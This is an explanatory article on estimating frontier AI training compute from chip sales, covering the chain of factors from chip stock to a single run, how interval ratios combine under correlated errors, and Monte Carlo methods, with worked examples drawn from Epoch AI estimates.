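# Correlated factors and compounding error in estimates of AI training compute from chip supply

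## From chip shipments to a single training run

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Analysts use it to compare models, forecast progress and judge which laws apply to which models. Developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models usually don't disclose it, so outsiders have to estimate it. One way is to start from the number of AI chips that chip makers have sold, which outsiders know better, and work down to a single training run.

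At each step from chip shipments to a single training run, the analyst multiplies by a number that is partly a guess. The possible error in the final figure depends on how uncertain each number is and on whether the errors are correlated.

### The chain

Written out, the multiplication is:

run FLOP = working chips (H100e) × developer share × training allocation × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × run length in seconds

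or, in symbols, C = N × s × a × p × u × t.

The second half of the calculation is older. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues gave it as a standard method for cases where the hardware is known: training time × number of chips × peak speed × utilization. The first three factors, N × s × a, replace the number of chips when only the company knows it. Dean (2025) used the full calculation in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario. For a run from July 2025 to February 2026, Dean estimated that the world had 18 million H100-equivalents and that the leading company had 9% of them, assumed that the company used 40% of its chips for training, and arrived at 4e27 FLOP (4 × 10^27).

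### Where each factor comes from

The number of working chips, N, is measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), after Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The nonprofit research institute Epoch AI maintains a database of chip sales. According to its *AI Chip Sales*, the institute converts chips to H100e by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. A plain count of chips would be misleading because it ignores differences in their power. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer ones are more powerful, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

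Chip makers do not consistently publish unit sales. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes quarterly revenue from AI computing, splits it among chip models using the company's earnings commentary, and divides by estimated prices. This method gave 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell generation through October 2025, excluding chips made for China. Nvidia's chief executive put the numbers at 4 million and 3 million. The estimate was therefore somewhat high for Hopper and about 15% low for Blackwell, which is reasonably accurate given that it relies on press reports of prices. For most intervals in the sales database, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

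The deployment lag is the time between a chip's sale and the start of its operation. Nvidia may book the revenue when it delivers the chip to a server manufacturer, which still has to assemble the server and ship it to a data center for installation. There is little evidence on how long the lag lasts. The cloud company CoreWeave disclosed an installation time of about three months in May 2025, and had cut it to "within weeks" by late that year. But overheating racks reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 systems for months in early 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters.

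The lag between a chip's sale and its first use matters a good deal because sales grow so fast. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that a one-quarter lag would leave about 16 million working, the amount sold by the end of September, and a two-quarter lag about 12 million. Using a single lag for all chips is also a simplification. If two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest start work at once, while cumulative sales triple over that year, then 56% of all chips sold are working, compared with 33% under a uniform one-year lag.

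The developer share, s, is the fraction of those working chips that one developer uses, whether it owns or rents them. OpenAI is the easiest case because it disclosed the electrical power of its computing fleet, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this power into chips, using the power draw of typical servers and the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling, and gets 1.74 million H100e. An estimate based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025 gives 1.64 million. Dividing the first figure by the stock of 16 million working chips gives a share of about 11%. For Google DeepMind, the analyst must also guess how Google divides its chips among the laboratory, cloud customers and its other products, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a wide range, from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e.

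The training allocation, a, has the least direct evidence of all the factors. It is the fraction of the developer's chips used for one final training run while that run lasts. The remaining chips answer users' requests, run experiments or generate training data. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split roughly evenly between research and development (R&D) and serving users. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. Their estimates for two Chinese developers, over later twelve-month periods, are 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax.

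Those percentages should not be used for a, because they divide spending on all of a year's final runs by the year's total spending, while a describes one run at one time. A run that occupies 20% of a constant fleet for 100 days uses only 5.5% of the year's chip time. OpenAI's final runs accounted for about $0.5 billion of the roughly $6.8 billion that Epoch AI estimates the company spent on computing in 2024, or 7%. An allocation of 20% for one large run is therefore plausible, though the spending data also fit other values. Half the fleet seems too high. Josh You of Epoch AI said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that tying up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", since the company needs them for users and experiments.

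Peak speed, p, comes from the manufacturer's specification. An H100 is rated at about 990 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Most chips gain speed in the same proportion when the numbers get shorter, so the choice of number length hardly affects the count of H100e. It does change p, so analysts have to measure utilization against the same peak that they multiply by.

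Utilization, u, is the computation a run achieves divided by that rated peak. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, formally defines it as the FLOP per second that go into the model's own calculations divided by the combined 16-bit peak of all the chips. Chips fall short of the peak because they wait for memory and for each other. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large distributed runs, and Sevilla and colleagues recommended 30% for language models. Smaller developers can get lower utilization. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes an open model, reports an average of 21%, the value to use in the chain, and a best stretch of 31% on a run with up to 512 chips.

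Run length, t, is how long the chips work on the run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 for 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. The training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, but Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, because a developer who started later would have better chips and algorithms.

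Denain and Wu count both pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and the post-training that follows as part of the run. Post-training can also be large. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection ran four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips for its Beam model. When the stages use different numbers of chips at different efficiencies, a and u in the chain are averages over all the stages.

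### A worked estimate

Here is the chain for a hypothetical OpenAI run on the fleet of late 2025.

| Factor | Value | Running product | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working chips, N | 16 million H100e | 16 million H100e | Sourced, with a one-quarter lag |
| Developer share, s | 11% | 1.76 million H100e | Sourced, from OpenAI's disclosed power |
| Training allocation, a | 20% | 352,000 H100e | Illustrative |
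| Peak speed, p | 990 trillion FLOP/s | 3.5e20 FLOP/s | Sourced, 16-bit specification |
| Utilization, u | 40% | 1.4e20 FLOP/s | Illustrative, within the usual range |
| Run length, t | 100 days (8.64 million seconds) | 1.2e27 FLOP | Illustrative |

This estimate is 2.4 times the compute of the largest publicly known training run, xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5e26 FLOP. It is less than a third of Dean's estimate of 4e27 FLOP. Dean's chip stock and share are close to the ones used here, but Dean assumes an allocation twice as high and a run more than twice as long, which accounts for most of the gap.

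### Intervals, and errors that go together

To show this uncertainty, analysts attach a 90% interval, a range they judge to have a 90% chance of containing the true value, with a 5% chance that the value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above. If their judgment is sound, about nine in ten such intervals will contain the true value. Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI's chips runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e. Its interval ratio, the upper end divided by the lower, is about 1.75. The GPT-4.5 figures above run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so they are 80% intervals, and their ratios would be larger at the 90% level.

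Two errors are correlated when learning about one would change what you expect of the other. Suppose the true chip stock turns out to be 1.3 times its estimate. The errors are positively correlated if this makes the true developer share more likely to be above its estimate, and negatively correlated if it makes the share more likely to be below. When both factors are 1.3 times their estimates, their product is 1.69 times its estimate. When one estimate is 1.3 times too low and the other is 1.3 times too high, the errors cancel and the product is exactly right.

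Two quantities that grow together do not necessarily have correlated forecast errors, though people often mistake a shared trend for such a correlation. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025 and that OpenAI's roughly quadrupled. A forecaster looking at 2027 already knows both trends and has built them into the central estimate. The interval is meant to cover what the forecaster did not foresee, and the trends by themselves do not show whether a surprise in one quantity comes with a surprise in the other.

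Forecast errors compound when they go in the same direction. Dean expected the world's stock of chips to grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it to grow 1.5-fold. Suppose demand for AI exceeds expectations, so that chip makers produce more than Dean forecast and the leading company uses its extra revenue to buy a larger share. Both forecasts would then be too low for the same reason, and their product would be further off than either. Demand would be a common driver, an uncertain quantity that affects several factors at once.

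Estimates can also be wrong together because they share a faulty input, even when no forecast is involved. To convert Anthropic's electrical power into chips, Epoch AI reused an assumption from its OpenAI model that equipment around the servers adds about 14% to the power they draw. If the real figure is 30%, each megawatt powers fewer chips than estimated, and the estimates for both companies are too high, so the errors would not cancel when the estimates are added together.

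Correlated forecast errors and shared inputs change how wide a forecast interval should be, but a shared trend that the forecaster has already accounted for does not.

The width of the interval matters most when the estimate is close to a fixed threshold. The EngGPT2 developers calculated 5.7e22 FLOP for their model, about 175 times below the 1e25 at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, so no plausible error would put it above that threshold. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 1e26 operations. For a developer with a quarter of OpenAI's chips, and the other inputs to the worked estimate unchanged, the central estimate is 3e26. If the upper end of the 90% interval is 4 times the lower end, the interval runs from 1.5e26 to 6e26, entirely above the SB 53 threshold. If the ratio is 16, it runs from 7.5e25 to 1.2e27. Assuming the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic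 scale, the chance that the run falls below the threshold is about 1 in 200 with the narrower interval and about 1 in 10 with the wider one.

Whether to treat the errors in the chain as independent is open to dispute. One view is that independence is a workable assumption, because the factors rest largely on separate evidence and nobody has measured the correlations. Another is that it makes the intervals too narrow, because a boom or slump in AI could push several factors in the same direction. A third is that it makes them too wide, because some errors cancel. For example, an analyst who overestimates the number of chips in the world will tend to underestimate the developer's share of them.

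## How uncertainties combine when factors are multiplied

The same formula works under all three views. It calculates the width of the interval for the whole run from the width of each factor's interval and the correlation between each pair of errors. The views differ only in which correlations to use.

### From a product to a sum

Products of uncertain numbers are easiest to handle as logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. Taking natural logarithms (ln) of the chain gives

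ln C = ln N + ln s + ln a + ln p + ln u + ln t

On a natural logarithmic scale, an estimate of half the true value and an estimate of double the true value are both off by 0.69.

The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root is the standard deviation, σ. Suppose a product has two factors, and the errors in their logarithms are e₁ and e₂, each averaging zero. The error in the logarithm of the product is e₁ + e₂, and its square is e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂. Now average over all the values the errors might take. The first two terms become the variances of the two factors. The average of e₁e₂ is ρσ₁σ₂, where ρ is the correlation, a number from −1 (the errors always offset each other) through 0 to 1 (they always go together). So

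variance of ln C = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

A longer chain has one variance for each factor and one correlation term for each pair of factors. Six factors make 15 pairs, so a full calculation needs 15 correlations. An analyst who assumes independence sets all 15 to zero.

This holds for distributions of any shape, but converting a variance to an interval requires assuming a shape. The usual choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity is normally distributed. If the logarithms of the factors are jointly normal, their sum is also normal, so the product is lognormal. Its 90% interval then extends 1.645 standard deviations (σ) to either side of the median on the logarithmic scale, so the logarithm of the interval ratio is 3.29σ. For an 80% interval, it is 2.56σ.

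### Working with interval ratios

Since the logarithm of every interval ratio is the same multiple of σ, an analyst can skip the standard deviations and combine the ratios directly, as long as they are all at the same probability level. With r₁ and r₂ for the ratios of the factors and R for the ratio of the product,

(ln R)² = (ln r₁)² + (ln r₂)² + 2ρ × ln r₁ × ln r₂

For example, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales database puts the price of Nvidia's GB200 chip at $33,000 to $42,000 and the premium for the newer GB300 at 10–20%. Assuming the two are uncorrelated, it estimates a GB300 price of $38,000 to $49,000. The interval ratios are 1.27 for the GB200 price and 1.09 for the premium (1.20 divided by 1.10). The formula combines them into 1.29, which matches the ratio for the estimated GB300 price. Multiplying low by low and high by high would have given a wider range, $36,300 to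 $50,400.

The formula also reproduces the result of a full simulation. For Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, Epoch AI multiplied Google's working chips (2.62 to 4.55 million H100e) by DeepMind's share of them (32–67%). The ratios of upper to lower bound for these two ranges are 1.74 and 2.09, which combine to 2.5 if the errors are independent. The simulated interval, 1.01 to 2.55 million H100e, also has a ratio of 2.5.

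Multiplying the ends of the intervals gives the correct interval for a product only when the factors' errors always go together. The forum post *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo simulations* takes three independent factors, each with an interval whose upper end is 100 times its lower end. Multiplying the ends gives the product a ratio of a million, but the correct ratio is about 2,900, because all three factors are unlikely to be near the top of their ranges at once, or all near the bottom. Slob (1994), in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*, gave the formulas for use in risk assessment, where products of lognormal quantities are common, and pointed out that a desk calculator is enough to apply them.

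For k factors that all have the same ratio r, and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the formula reduces to

ln R = ln r × √(k(1 + (k − 1)ρ))

If four factors are each uncertain by a factor of 2 either way, r is 4. When they are independent, the square root is 2 and the interval ratio R is 4², or 16. With a correlation of 0.3 between every pair, which many people would call weak, the square root is 2.76 and R is 46, nearly three times as large. With a correlation of 1, the square root is 4 and R is 4⁴, or 256.

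Correlation also matters more when more factors are multiplied. The width on the logarithmic scale grows with the square root of the number of factors if their errors are independent, but with a fixed positive correlation it eventually grows in proportion to the number of factors, because the number of pairs rises much faster. For example, if six factors each have a ratio of 4, their product has a ratio of 30 when they are independent and 215 when every correlation is 0.3.

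In practice, some factors are more uncertain than others, and the most uncertain one tends to dominate the product's uncertainty. If one factor has a ratio of 20 and another a ratio of 2, the product's ratio is 22 when they are independent, so the narrower factor adds little. If their correlation is 0.5, the product's ratio is 30. A factor that seems precise enough to ignore can therefore widen the interval noticeably if its error is positively correlated with that of a poorly known factor.

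### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., 2024) estimated how large a training run would be feasible by 2030. When it was published in August 2024, the largest runs had used about 5e25 FLOP. It treated electric power, chip manufacturing, data and communication delays as separate limits and concluded that a run of 2e29 FLOP was likely to be feasible, with power the tightest limit. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, also found that the growth could continue to 2030. The chip limit is useful here because Epoch AI calculated it with a version of the chip-to-run chain.

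Epoch AI expected production of AI processors to grow by 30–100% a year, limited mainly by the packaging step that joins processors to memory and by the supply of the memory itself. It also expected new chips to get 44% faster each year. From these rates, it estimated that the world's stock of chips in 2030 could perform 2e30 to 4e31 FLOP in a year of operation. One laboratory might have 10–40% of the chips, and a run might last two to nine months. All the ranges in the report are 80% intervals, so they can go into the formula together. The top of the range is 20 times the bottom for the world's stock, 4 times for the laboratory's share and 4.5 times for the length of the run.

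With independent errors, the squared logarithms are 8.97, 1.92 and 2.26, which add up to 13.16. The square root is 3.63, so the ratio is e^3.63, or about 38. A correlation of 0.5 between supply and share adds 2 × 0.5 × 3.00 × 1.39, or 4.15, to the sum and raises the ratio to 64. The table gives this and other cases. If all three factors are lognormal, the median of each is the square root of the product of its lower and upper ends, and the median run is 6.3e29 FLOP in every row of the table.

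| Correlation between errors | Interval ratio | 80% interval (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 between supply and share | 20 | 1.4e29 to 2.8e30 |
| None | 38 | 1.0e29 to 3.9e30 |
| 0.5 between supply and share | 64 | 7.9e28 to 5.1e30 |
| 0.5 between every pair | 133 | 5.5e28 to 7.3e30 |
| 1 between every pair | 360 | 3.3e28 to 1.2e31 |

Changing the sign of one of the three correlations, without making it stronger, raises the ratio from 20 to 64. Correlations involving supply affect the ratio most because supply is by far the most uncertain factor. If the only correlation were one of 0.5 between share and run length, the ratio would rise only from 38 to 50.

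Epoch AI's own range for the chip limit was 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP, also a ratio of 50, with a median of 9e29. Epoch AI did not include a correlation between supply and share, although a mild positive one could explain why the ratio falls between 38 and 64. An appendix lists the model's correlations, and none involves the share. Two of them do affect the chip calculation. Run length has a correlation of 0.5 with the growth of chip production and −0.7 with the growth of chip efficiency.

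The inputs to Epoch AI's model also differ from the three simple ranges. Another appendix gives the share as 26%, with an interval of 16–40%, which combines two factors of the chain. Epoch AI estimated that Google, the best-supplied company, had 20–50% of the world's AI chips, and assumed that a company would use 80% of its chips for training. It based the 80% on the argument that if serving last year's models takes as much computing as training them did, and training compute quadruples every year, most of the fleet is left over for new training. It did not give the 80% an interval. With the share at 16–40%, the independent ratio drops from 38 to 32. If the allocation instead had an interval of 20–80%, the ratio would be 42 and the central estimate would fall by half.

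As an intermediate step, Epoch AI estimated that 20 to 400 million H100e would be available for the run, a ratio of 20. Multiplying by an independent run length would raise the ratio to only 29. Reaching the published ratio of 50 takes a correlation of about 0.45 between run length and the number of chips, so the correlation of 0.5 in the report's appendix probably accounts for much of the difference. This explanation is uncertain because the published figures have one significant digit. A lower end of 1e29 could be as high as 1.5e29 before rounding, and the unrounded ratio could be anywhere from about 30 to 58.

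The model's positive correlation between run length and available chips does not match Epoch AI's reason for it, which is that developers would train for longer if chip manufacturing held them back. Runs would then be longest when chip production grew slowest, which is a negative correlation. If the correlation were −0.5, the ratio would be about 13 instead of 50.

The comparison with the published range is a reasonable check on the arithmetic, since a three-line calculation comes close to the result of a detailed simulation. It does not show how chip supply, shares and run lengths actually vary, because the model's builders chose its correlations by judgment, and those choices partly determine the width of its output.

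### The median, the mean and the tails

The median run in the table is the same in every row because correlation does not affect the median of a lognormal product. ln C is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means whether or not the terms are correlated. Because ln C is normally distributed, its median equals its mean, so correlation does not change its median either. The median of C is therefore the product of the factors' medians, and an analyst who publishes only a median will report the same figure whether or not they account for correlation.

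Positive correlation between the factors raises the mean of their product, C. Suppose chip supply and the developer's share are each equally likely to be half or double their estimates. If the two are independent, the product is a quarter of its estimate one time in four, equal to its estimate half the time, and four times its estimate one time in four, so its mean is 1.56 times the estimate. If the errors always go together, the product is equally likely to be a quarter of its estimate or four times its estimate, and the mean is 2.13 times the estimate. The mean is higher in the second case because both extremes are more likely, and the high one raises the average more than the low one reduces it.

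For a lognormal distribution, the mean divided by the median is exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. In the 2030 example, σ is ln 38 ÷ 2.56, or 1.42, when the factors are independent, and the mean is 2.7 times the median. When every pair of factors has a correlation of 0.5, σ is 1.91 and the mean is 6.2 times the median. Mistaking Epoch AI's 80% intervals for 90% intervals would reduce these ratios to 1.8 and 3.0.

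Correlation also makes extreme outcomes more likely in both directions. The chance that the chip limit is above 1e31 FLOP, 16 times the median, is 2.6% if the factors are independent and 7.4% if every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The chance that the limit is below 4e28 FLOP, one-sixteenth of the median, rises by the same amount.

A mean 6.2 times the median should be treated with caution, because it depends on outcomes that may be impossible. Epoch AI also considered a scenario in which TSMC, the company that makes most advanced chips, used all of its most advanced capacity for AI processors until 2030, and the resulting range for the largest training run had an upper end of 2e31 FLOP. In the lognormal with all correlations at 0.5, only 3.5% of outcomes exceed that figure, but they contribute more than half of the mean. The median and the 80% interval are much less sensitive to these extreme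 outcomes.

### Monte Carlo simulation

Most analysts use Monte Carlo simulation instead of the formula. It works for distributions of any shape and for calculations that mix multiplication with addition. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the international guide to the method for measurement scientists, covers models with any number of inputs and one output. The procedure for the three factors of the 2030 example is as follows.

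1. Choose a distribution for each input. Here all three are lognormal, with the medians and 80% intervals given above.
2. Draw one random value from each. Suppose the random numbers put supply 1 standard deviation above its median on the logarithmic scale, the share 0.5 below, and run length 0.3 above. Supply is then 2.9e31 FLOP per year, the share is 15%, and the run lasts 5.1 months.
3. Multiply them, with the run length as a fraction of a year. This draw gives 1.9e30 FLOP.
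4. Repeat thousands of times, with new random numbers each time.
5. Sort the results and read off the interval. With 10,000 draws, the 80% interval runs from about the 1,000th smallest result to the 9,000th, and the median is in the middle.

Epoch AI uses 10,000 draws to estimate the parts that go into AI chips and reports 90% intervals, according to its *FAQ* on those estimates. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* describes the same procedure for AI developers, with the median of the simulated values as the central estimate.

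Correlation enters at the second step. To give supply and share a correlation of ρ, the analyst replaces the share's random number with ρ times supply's number plus √(1 − ρ²) times the share's original number. With a correlation of 0.5, the share's number in the draw above becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.87 × (−0.5), or 0.07. The share is now 21% instead of 15%, because supply was high in this draw, and the product is 2.5e30 FLOP. Over many draws, the correlation widens the interval to the ratio of 64 in the table. Epoch AI's 2024 model used a more general version of this step, a Gaussian copula, which can link inputs that are not lognormal.

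An analyst who skips this step has assumed independence, perhaps without noticing. ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2008), the same guide under another title, allows for inputs that are not independent, but the user has to supply a joint distribution that specifies how they vary together. Running more draws doesn't correct a wrong assumption of independence. With 10,000 draws of the 2030 example, chance typically moves each end of the 80% interval by about 2%. A million draws would make that error negligible, but the ratio between the interval's ends would still be 38 when it should perhaps have been 64 or 20.

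### Where the lognormal fails

A lognormal distribution can produce any positive value, including values above 1, which are impossible for a share. For the fraction of Meta's chips that its AI laboratory used at the end of 2025, Epoch AI chose a lognormal with a 90% interval of 33–80%. Without limits, this distribution would put about 2% of draws above 90% and 0.7% above 100%, so Epoch AI cut it off at 10% and 90%, which barely changes the 90% interval. The upper limit matters more when the share is positively correlated with supply, because the draws with the most chips are then most likely to have an impossible share. Without the limit, the formula would exaggerate the top of the range. A common remedy is to use a normal distribution for the log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), which keeps every draw of the share between 0 and 1.

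The sum of two lognormal quantities is not lognormal, and its relative uncertainty can be smaller than that of either quantity. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned 0.95 to 1.58 million H100e of Nvidia chips and 3.07 to 4.55 million H100e of its own TPUs. The ratio of upper to lower bound is 1.66 for the Nvidia chips and 1.48 for the TPUs. If the two are drawn independently, the interval for the total is 4.25 to 5.85 million, a ratio of 1.38. Multiplying two independent factors, by contrast, always makes the relative uncertainty larger. The compute used in a training run with several stages is also a sum, so an analyst who estimates the stages separately can't combine them with the formula for products.

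Some uncertainty is about which of two things is true. For example, OpenAI did not make clear whether its power figure covered only computing equipment or also cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI gives the first reading a 90% chance and the second a 10% chance. Under the second, the power of the equipment is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. The resulting correction has a median of 0.99 and a 90% interval of 0.73 to 1.05. A lognormal with the same interval would have a median of 0.88, so using one would wrongly lower the estimate of OpenAI's chips by about 11%. A simulation can easily avoid this error by first drawing which reading is true and then drawing the size of the correction.

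Analysts sometimes choose a uniform distribution, in which all values between two limits are equally likely, or a triangular one, in which the likelihood falls off in straight lines from a peak. Both rule out anything beyond the limits, which is appropriate for rounding. OpenAI appears to have rounded its power to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts, so Epoch AI uses a triangular distribution that ends 50 megawatts either side of the figure. Neither distribution suits chip supply in 2030, because nobody knows the limits. If an analyst turned Epoch AI's range of 2e30 to 4e31 FLOP into a uniform distribution, the 80% interval would shrink to 5.8e30 to 3.6e31, and the ratio of its upper bound to its lower bound would fall from 20 to 6. The median would also more than double, from 8.9e30 to 2.1e31, because most of the range lies near the top on a linear scale.

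The choice of distribution matters less for inputs with narrower ranges. In January 2026, Epoch AI switched its prices for AMD chips from a uniform to a lognormal distribution, and those for TPUs from a normal to a lognormal. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes the effect on medians and intervals as minor. In the same update, new assumptions about TPU profit margins and how quickly Google moved to newer models raised the estimate of TPU computing power by 36%.

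## The case for treating the factors as independent

Nobody has measured any of the 15 correlations between the factors that link chip supply to training compute. An analyst can justify setting them all to zero, even without believing that the errors are unrelated, if zero does less harm than any other value the analyst could defend.

### Too little data to measure a correlation

To measure the correlation between two errors, an analyst needs cases in which someone estimated both factors and later learned their true values. Developers rarely disclose those values, and even full disclosure would cover only a few years. Suppose an analyst had estimated chip supply and a developer's share every year from 2017 to 2023 and found a correlation of 0.5 between the errors. With seven data points, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.41 to 0.91. It would take about 16 years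 of such data to rule out a correlation of zero.

For some factors there is even less evidence. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the total computing developers use, including experiments and failed attempts, is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. This estimate is based on three language models (GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM) and one figure for Meta's AI infrastructure as a whole. Four cases can support a rough range, but they can't show whether a developer with more chips than expected uses a larger or smaller fraction of them for the final run.

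Often even the sign of a correlation is unclear. Google owns both Nvidia chips and its own TPUs, and Epoch AI drew the two quantities independently while acknowledging that their errors could be positively or negatively correlated. A mistake about Google's total purchases would push both estimates in the same direction. But if Google buys fewer Nvidia chips when it makes more TPUs, an overestimate of one would tend to come with an underestimate of the other. The assumed correlation hardly matters in this case, since the interval ratio for Google DeepMind's chips is about 2.5 if the correlation is −0.5 and 2.6 if it is 0.5.

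A similar problem arises in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which forecasts the largest training run from investment, hardware and run length. If investment is higher than expected, chip makers may put more effort into improving their hardware. Faster improvement could lead developers to shorten their runs, because older chips become less attractive. The first effect would make the forecast of the largest run more uncertain, while the second would make it less so. Epoch AI mentions these effects but does not model them.

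When the sign of the correlation is unknown, assuming zero limits the possible error. In the 2030 example, the interval ratio was 20 with a correlation of −0.5 between supply and share, 38 with no correlation and 64 with a correlation of 0.5. An analyst who assumes 0.5 when the true correlation is −0.5 will get a ratio 3.2 times the correct one. An analyst who assumes zero will be wrong by a factor of at most 1.9, provided the true correlation is between −0.5 and 0.5. Assuming 0.5 when the true correlation is zero distorts the ratio by the same factor as assuming zero when it is 0.5.

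This is a good argument as long as the analyst has no idea whether a correlation is positive or negative. If the analyst has reason to think it is positive, zero is too low an estimate.

### One factor often dominates

When one factor accounts for most of an interval's width, an analyst can learn more by studying that factor than by studying correlations. In its forecast of model counts, Epoch AI put the uncertainty about investment in the largest run at a factor of about 300 in 2030, compared with 3 to 10 for hardware efficiency and training time. If the ratios are 300 for investment, 10 for efficiency and 3 for training time, and the errors are independent, the ratio for the product is about 520 and investment accounts for 83% of the variance. Removing all uncertainty about the other two factors would reduce the ratio only to 300. Narrowing the range for investment from 300 to 17, which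 halves its width on a logarithmic scale, would reduce it to 46.

The ratio of 300 may be too high, since Epoch AI's low and high scenarios for that investment, $30 billion and $1 trillion, differ by a factor of only 33. At that ratio, investment would still account for about 65% of the variance.

Knowing which factor contributes most of the uncertainty is more useful for choosing what to research than for deciding whether correlations can be ignored, because a factor with a very wide range also magnifies the effect of its correlations. If investment and hardware efficiency had a correlation of 0.5, for example, the ratio would rise from 520 to about 1,400.

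Still, analysts often have more pressing problems than correlation. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025 as OpenAI did. Yet in a memo for investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's data center capacity at about three-quarters of its own at the end of that year. The two ratios differ by a factor of 1.8. Epoch AI relied mainly on the memo, and suggested that Anthropic's capacity may have grown late in the year or that its chips may be cheaper. Explaining the gap would improve an estimate of the compute used in Anthropic's training runs more than guessing the correlation between the estimate's factors.

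### The choice of distribution

Risk analysts faced the same question in the 1990s, as Monte Carlo simulation became more popular. Earlier work on sums of variables and products of lognormal variables had found that correlation had little effect on the main part of the resulting distribution unless both the correlation and the variances were large. In *Correlated Inputs in Quantitative Risk Assessment*, Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg (1995) extended this work to sums, products and quotients of two variables, trying every pairing of normal, lognormal, uniform and triangular distributions. The effects of correlation were similar to those for lognormal variables and relatively small overall, while using a different distribution could have a large effect.

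The 2030 example fits this finding, since switching chip supply from a lognormal to a uniform distribution made more difference than adding a correlation of 0.5. The same is true for smaller ranges. If an analyst gives the training allocation a 90% interval of 10–40%, the median is 20% with a lognormal distribution and 25% with a uniform one. Choosing the uniform distribution alone raises the central estimate of the run's compute by a quarter, which no correlation between lognormal factors can do.

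Bukowski and colleagues' result has an exception that covers some chip calculations, but not the estimate of Google DeepMind's chips. That estimate has two factors with ratios of about 2. A correlation of 0.5 between them would change the interval from 1.01–2.55 million H100e to about 0.90–2.77 million, moving each end by roughly a tenth.

A single training run is a harder case because it has more factors, and some of them are wide. Take the hypothetical OpenAI run from the worked estimate, with peak speed treated as known:

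- OpenAI's chips have a ratio of 1.75.
- An allocation of 10–40% has a ratio of 4.
- Utilization of 20–60%, the range that Epoch AI took from its historical data, has a ratio of 3.
- Run length has a ratio of 2.2, if it is as uncertain as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 once that range is converted to the 90% level.

If we treat the ranges for all four factors as 90% intervals, the ratio for the run is 7.5 when the errors are independent. A correlation of 0.5 between chips and allocation alone would raise it to 9.0, a change many readers would hardly notice. But a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of factors would raise it to 15, and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair would raise it to 21.

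The error from assuming independence depends on how many of the correlations are positive. Bukowski and colleagues studied two variables at a time, which have only one correlation between them. Four uncertain factors have six, and if all six are positive, their effects add up even when each is weak. A defender of independence can object that this requires a strong assumption about the signs. Utilization, for instance, depends largely on engineering, and it isn't obvious why an analyst who underestimates the number of chips OpenAI has should also underestimate how efficiently they run. If some correlations are positive and others negative, much of their combined effect cancels out.

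The exception applies more clearly to forecasts for 2030, because chip supply is so uncertain that a single correlation of 0.5 makes a substantial difference.

The US Environmental Protection Agency took a similar position in its *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997). It told risk assessors to identify the most important inputs first, and allowed them to leave minor ones out of the full simulation. They were to account for any correlation that had a significant effect, and to take particular care when the question concerned the upper end of the distribution. If they suspected a correlation but had no data on it, they were to try a range of values and report the results. Under this advice, analysts can reasonably treat inputs as independent, but only after testing the alternatives.

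### What analysts do in practice

Most published estimates in this field draw at least the main factors independently. For example, Epoch AI simulated the 2025 supply chain for AI chips to estimate how much of three inputs went to the four largest designers of these chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. The inputs were advanced processor dies, high-bandwidth memory, and the packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI drew each uncertain quantity, such as wafer prices, manufacturing yields and the delays between production stages, independently from a triangular distribution.

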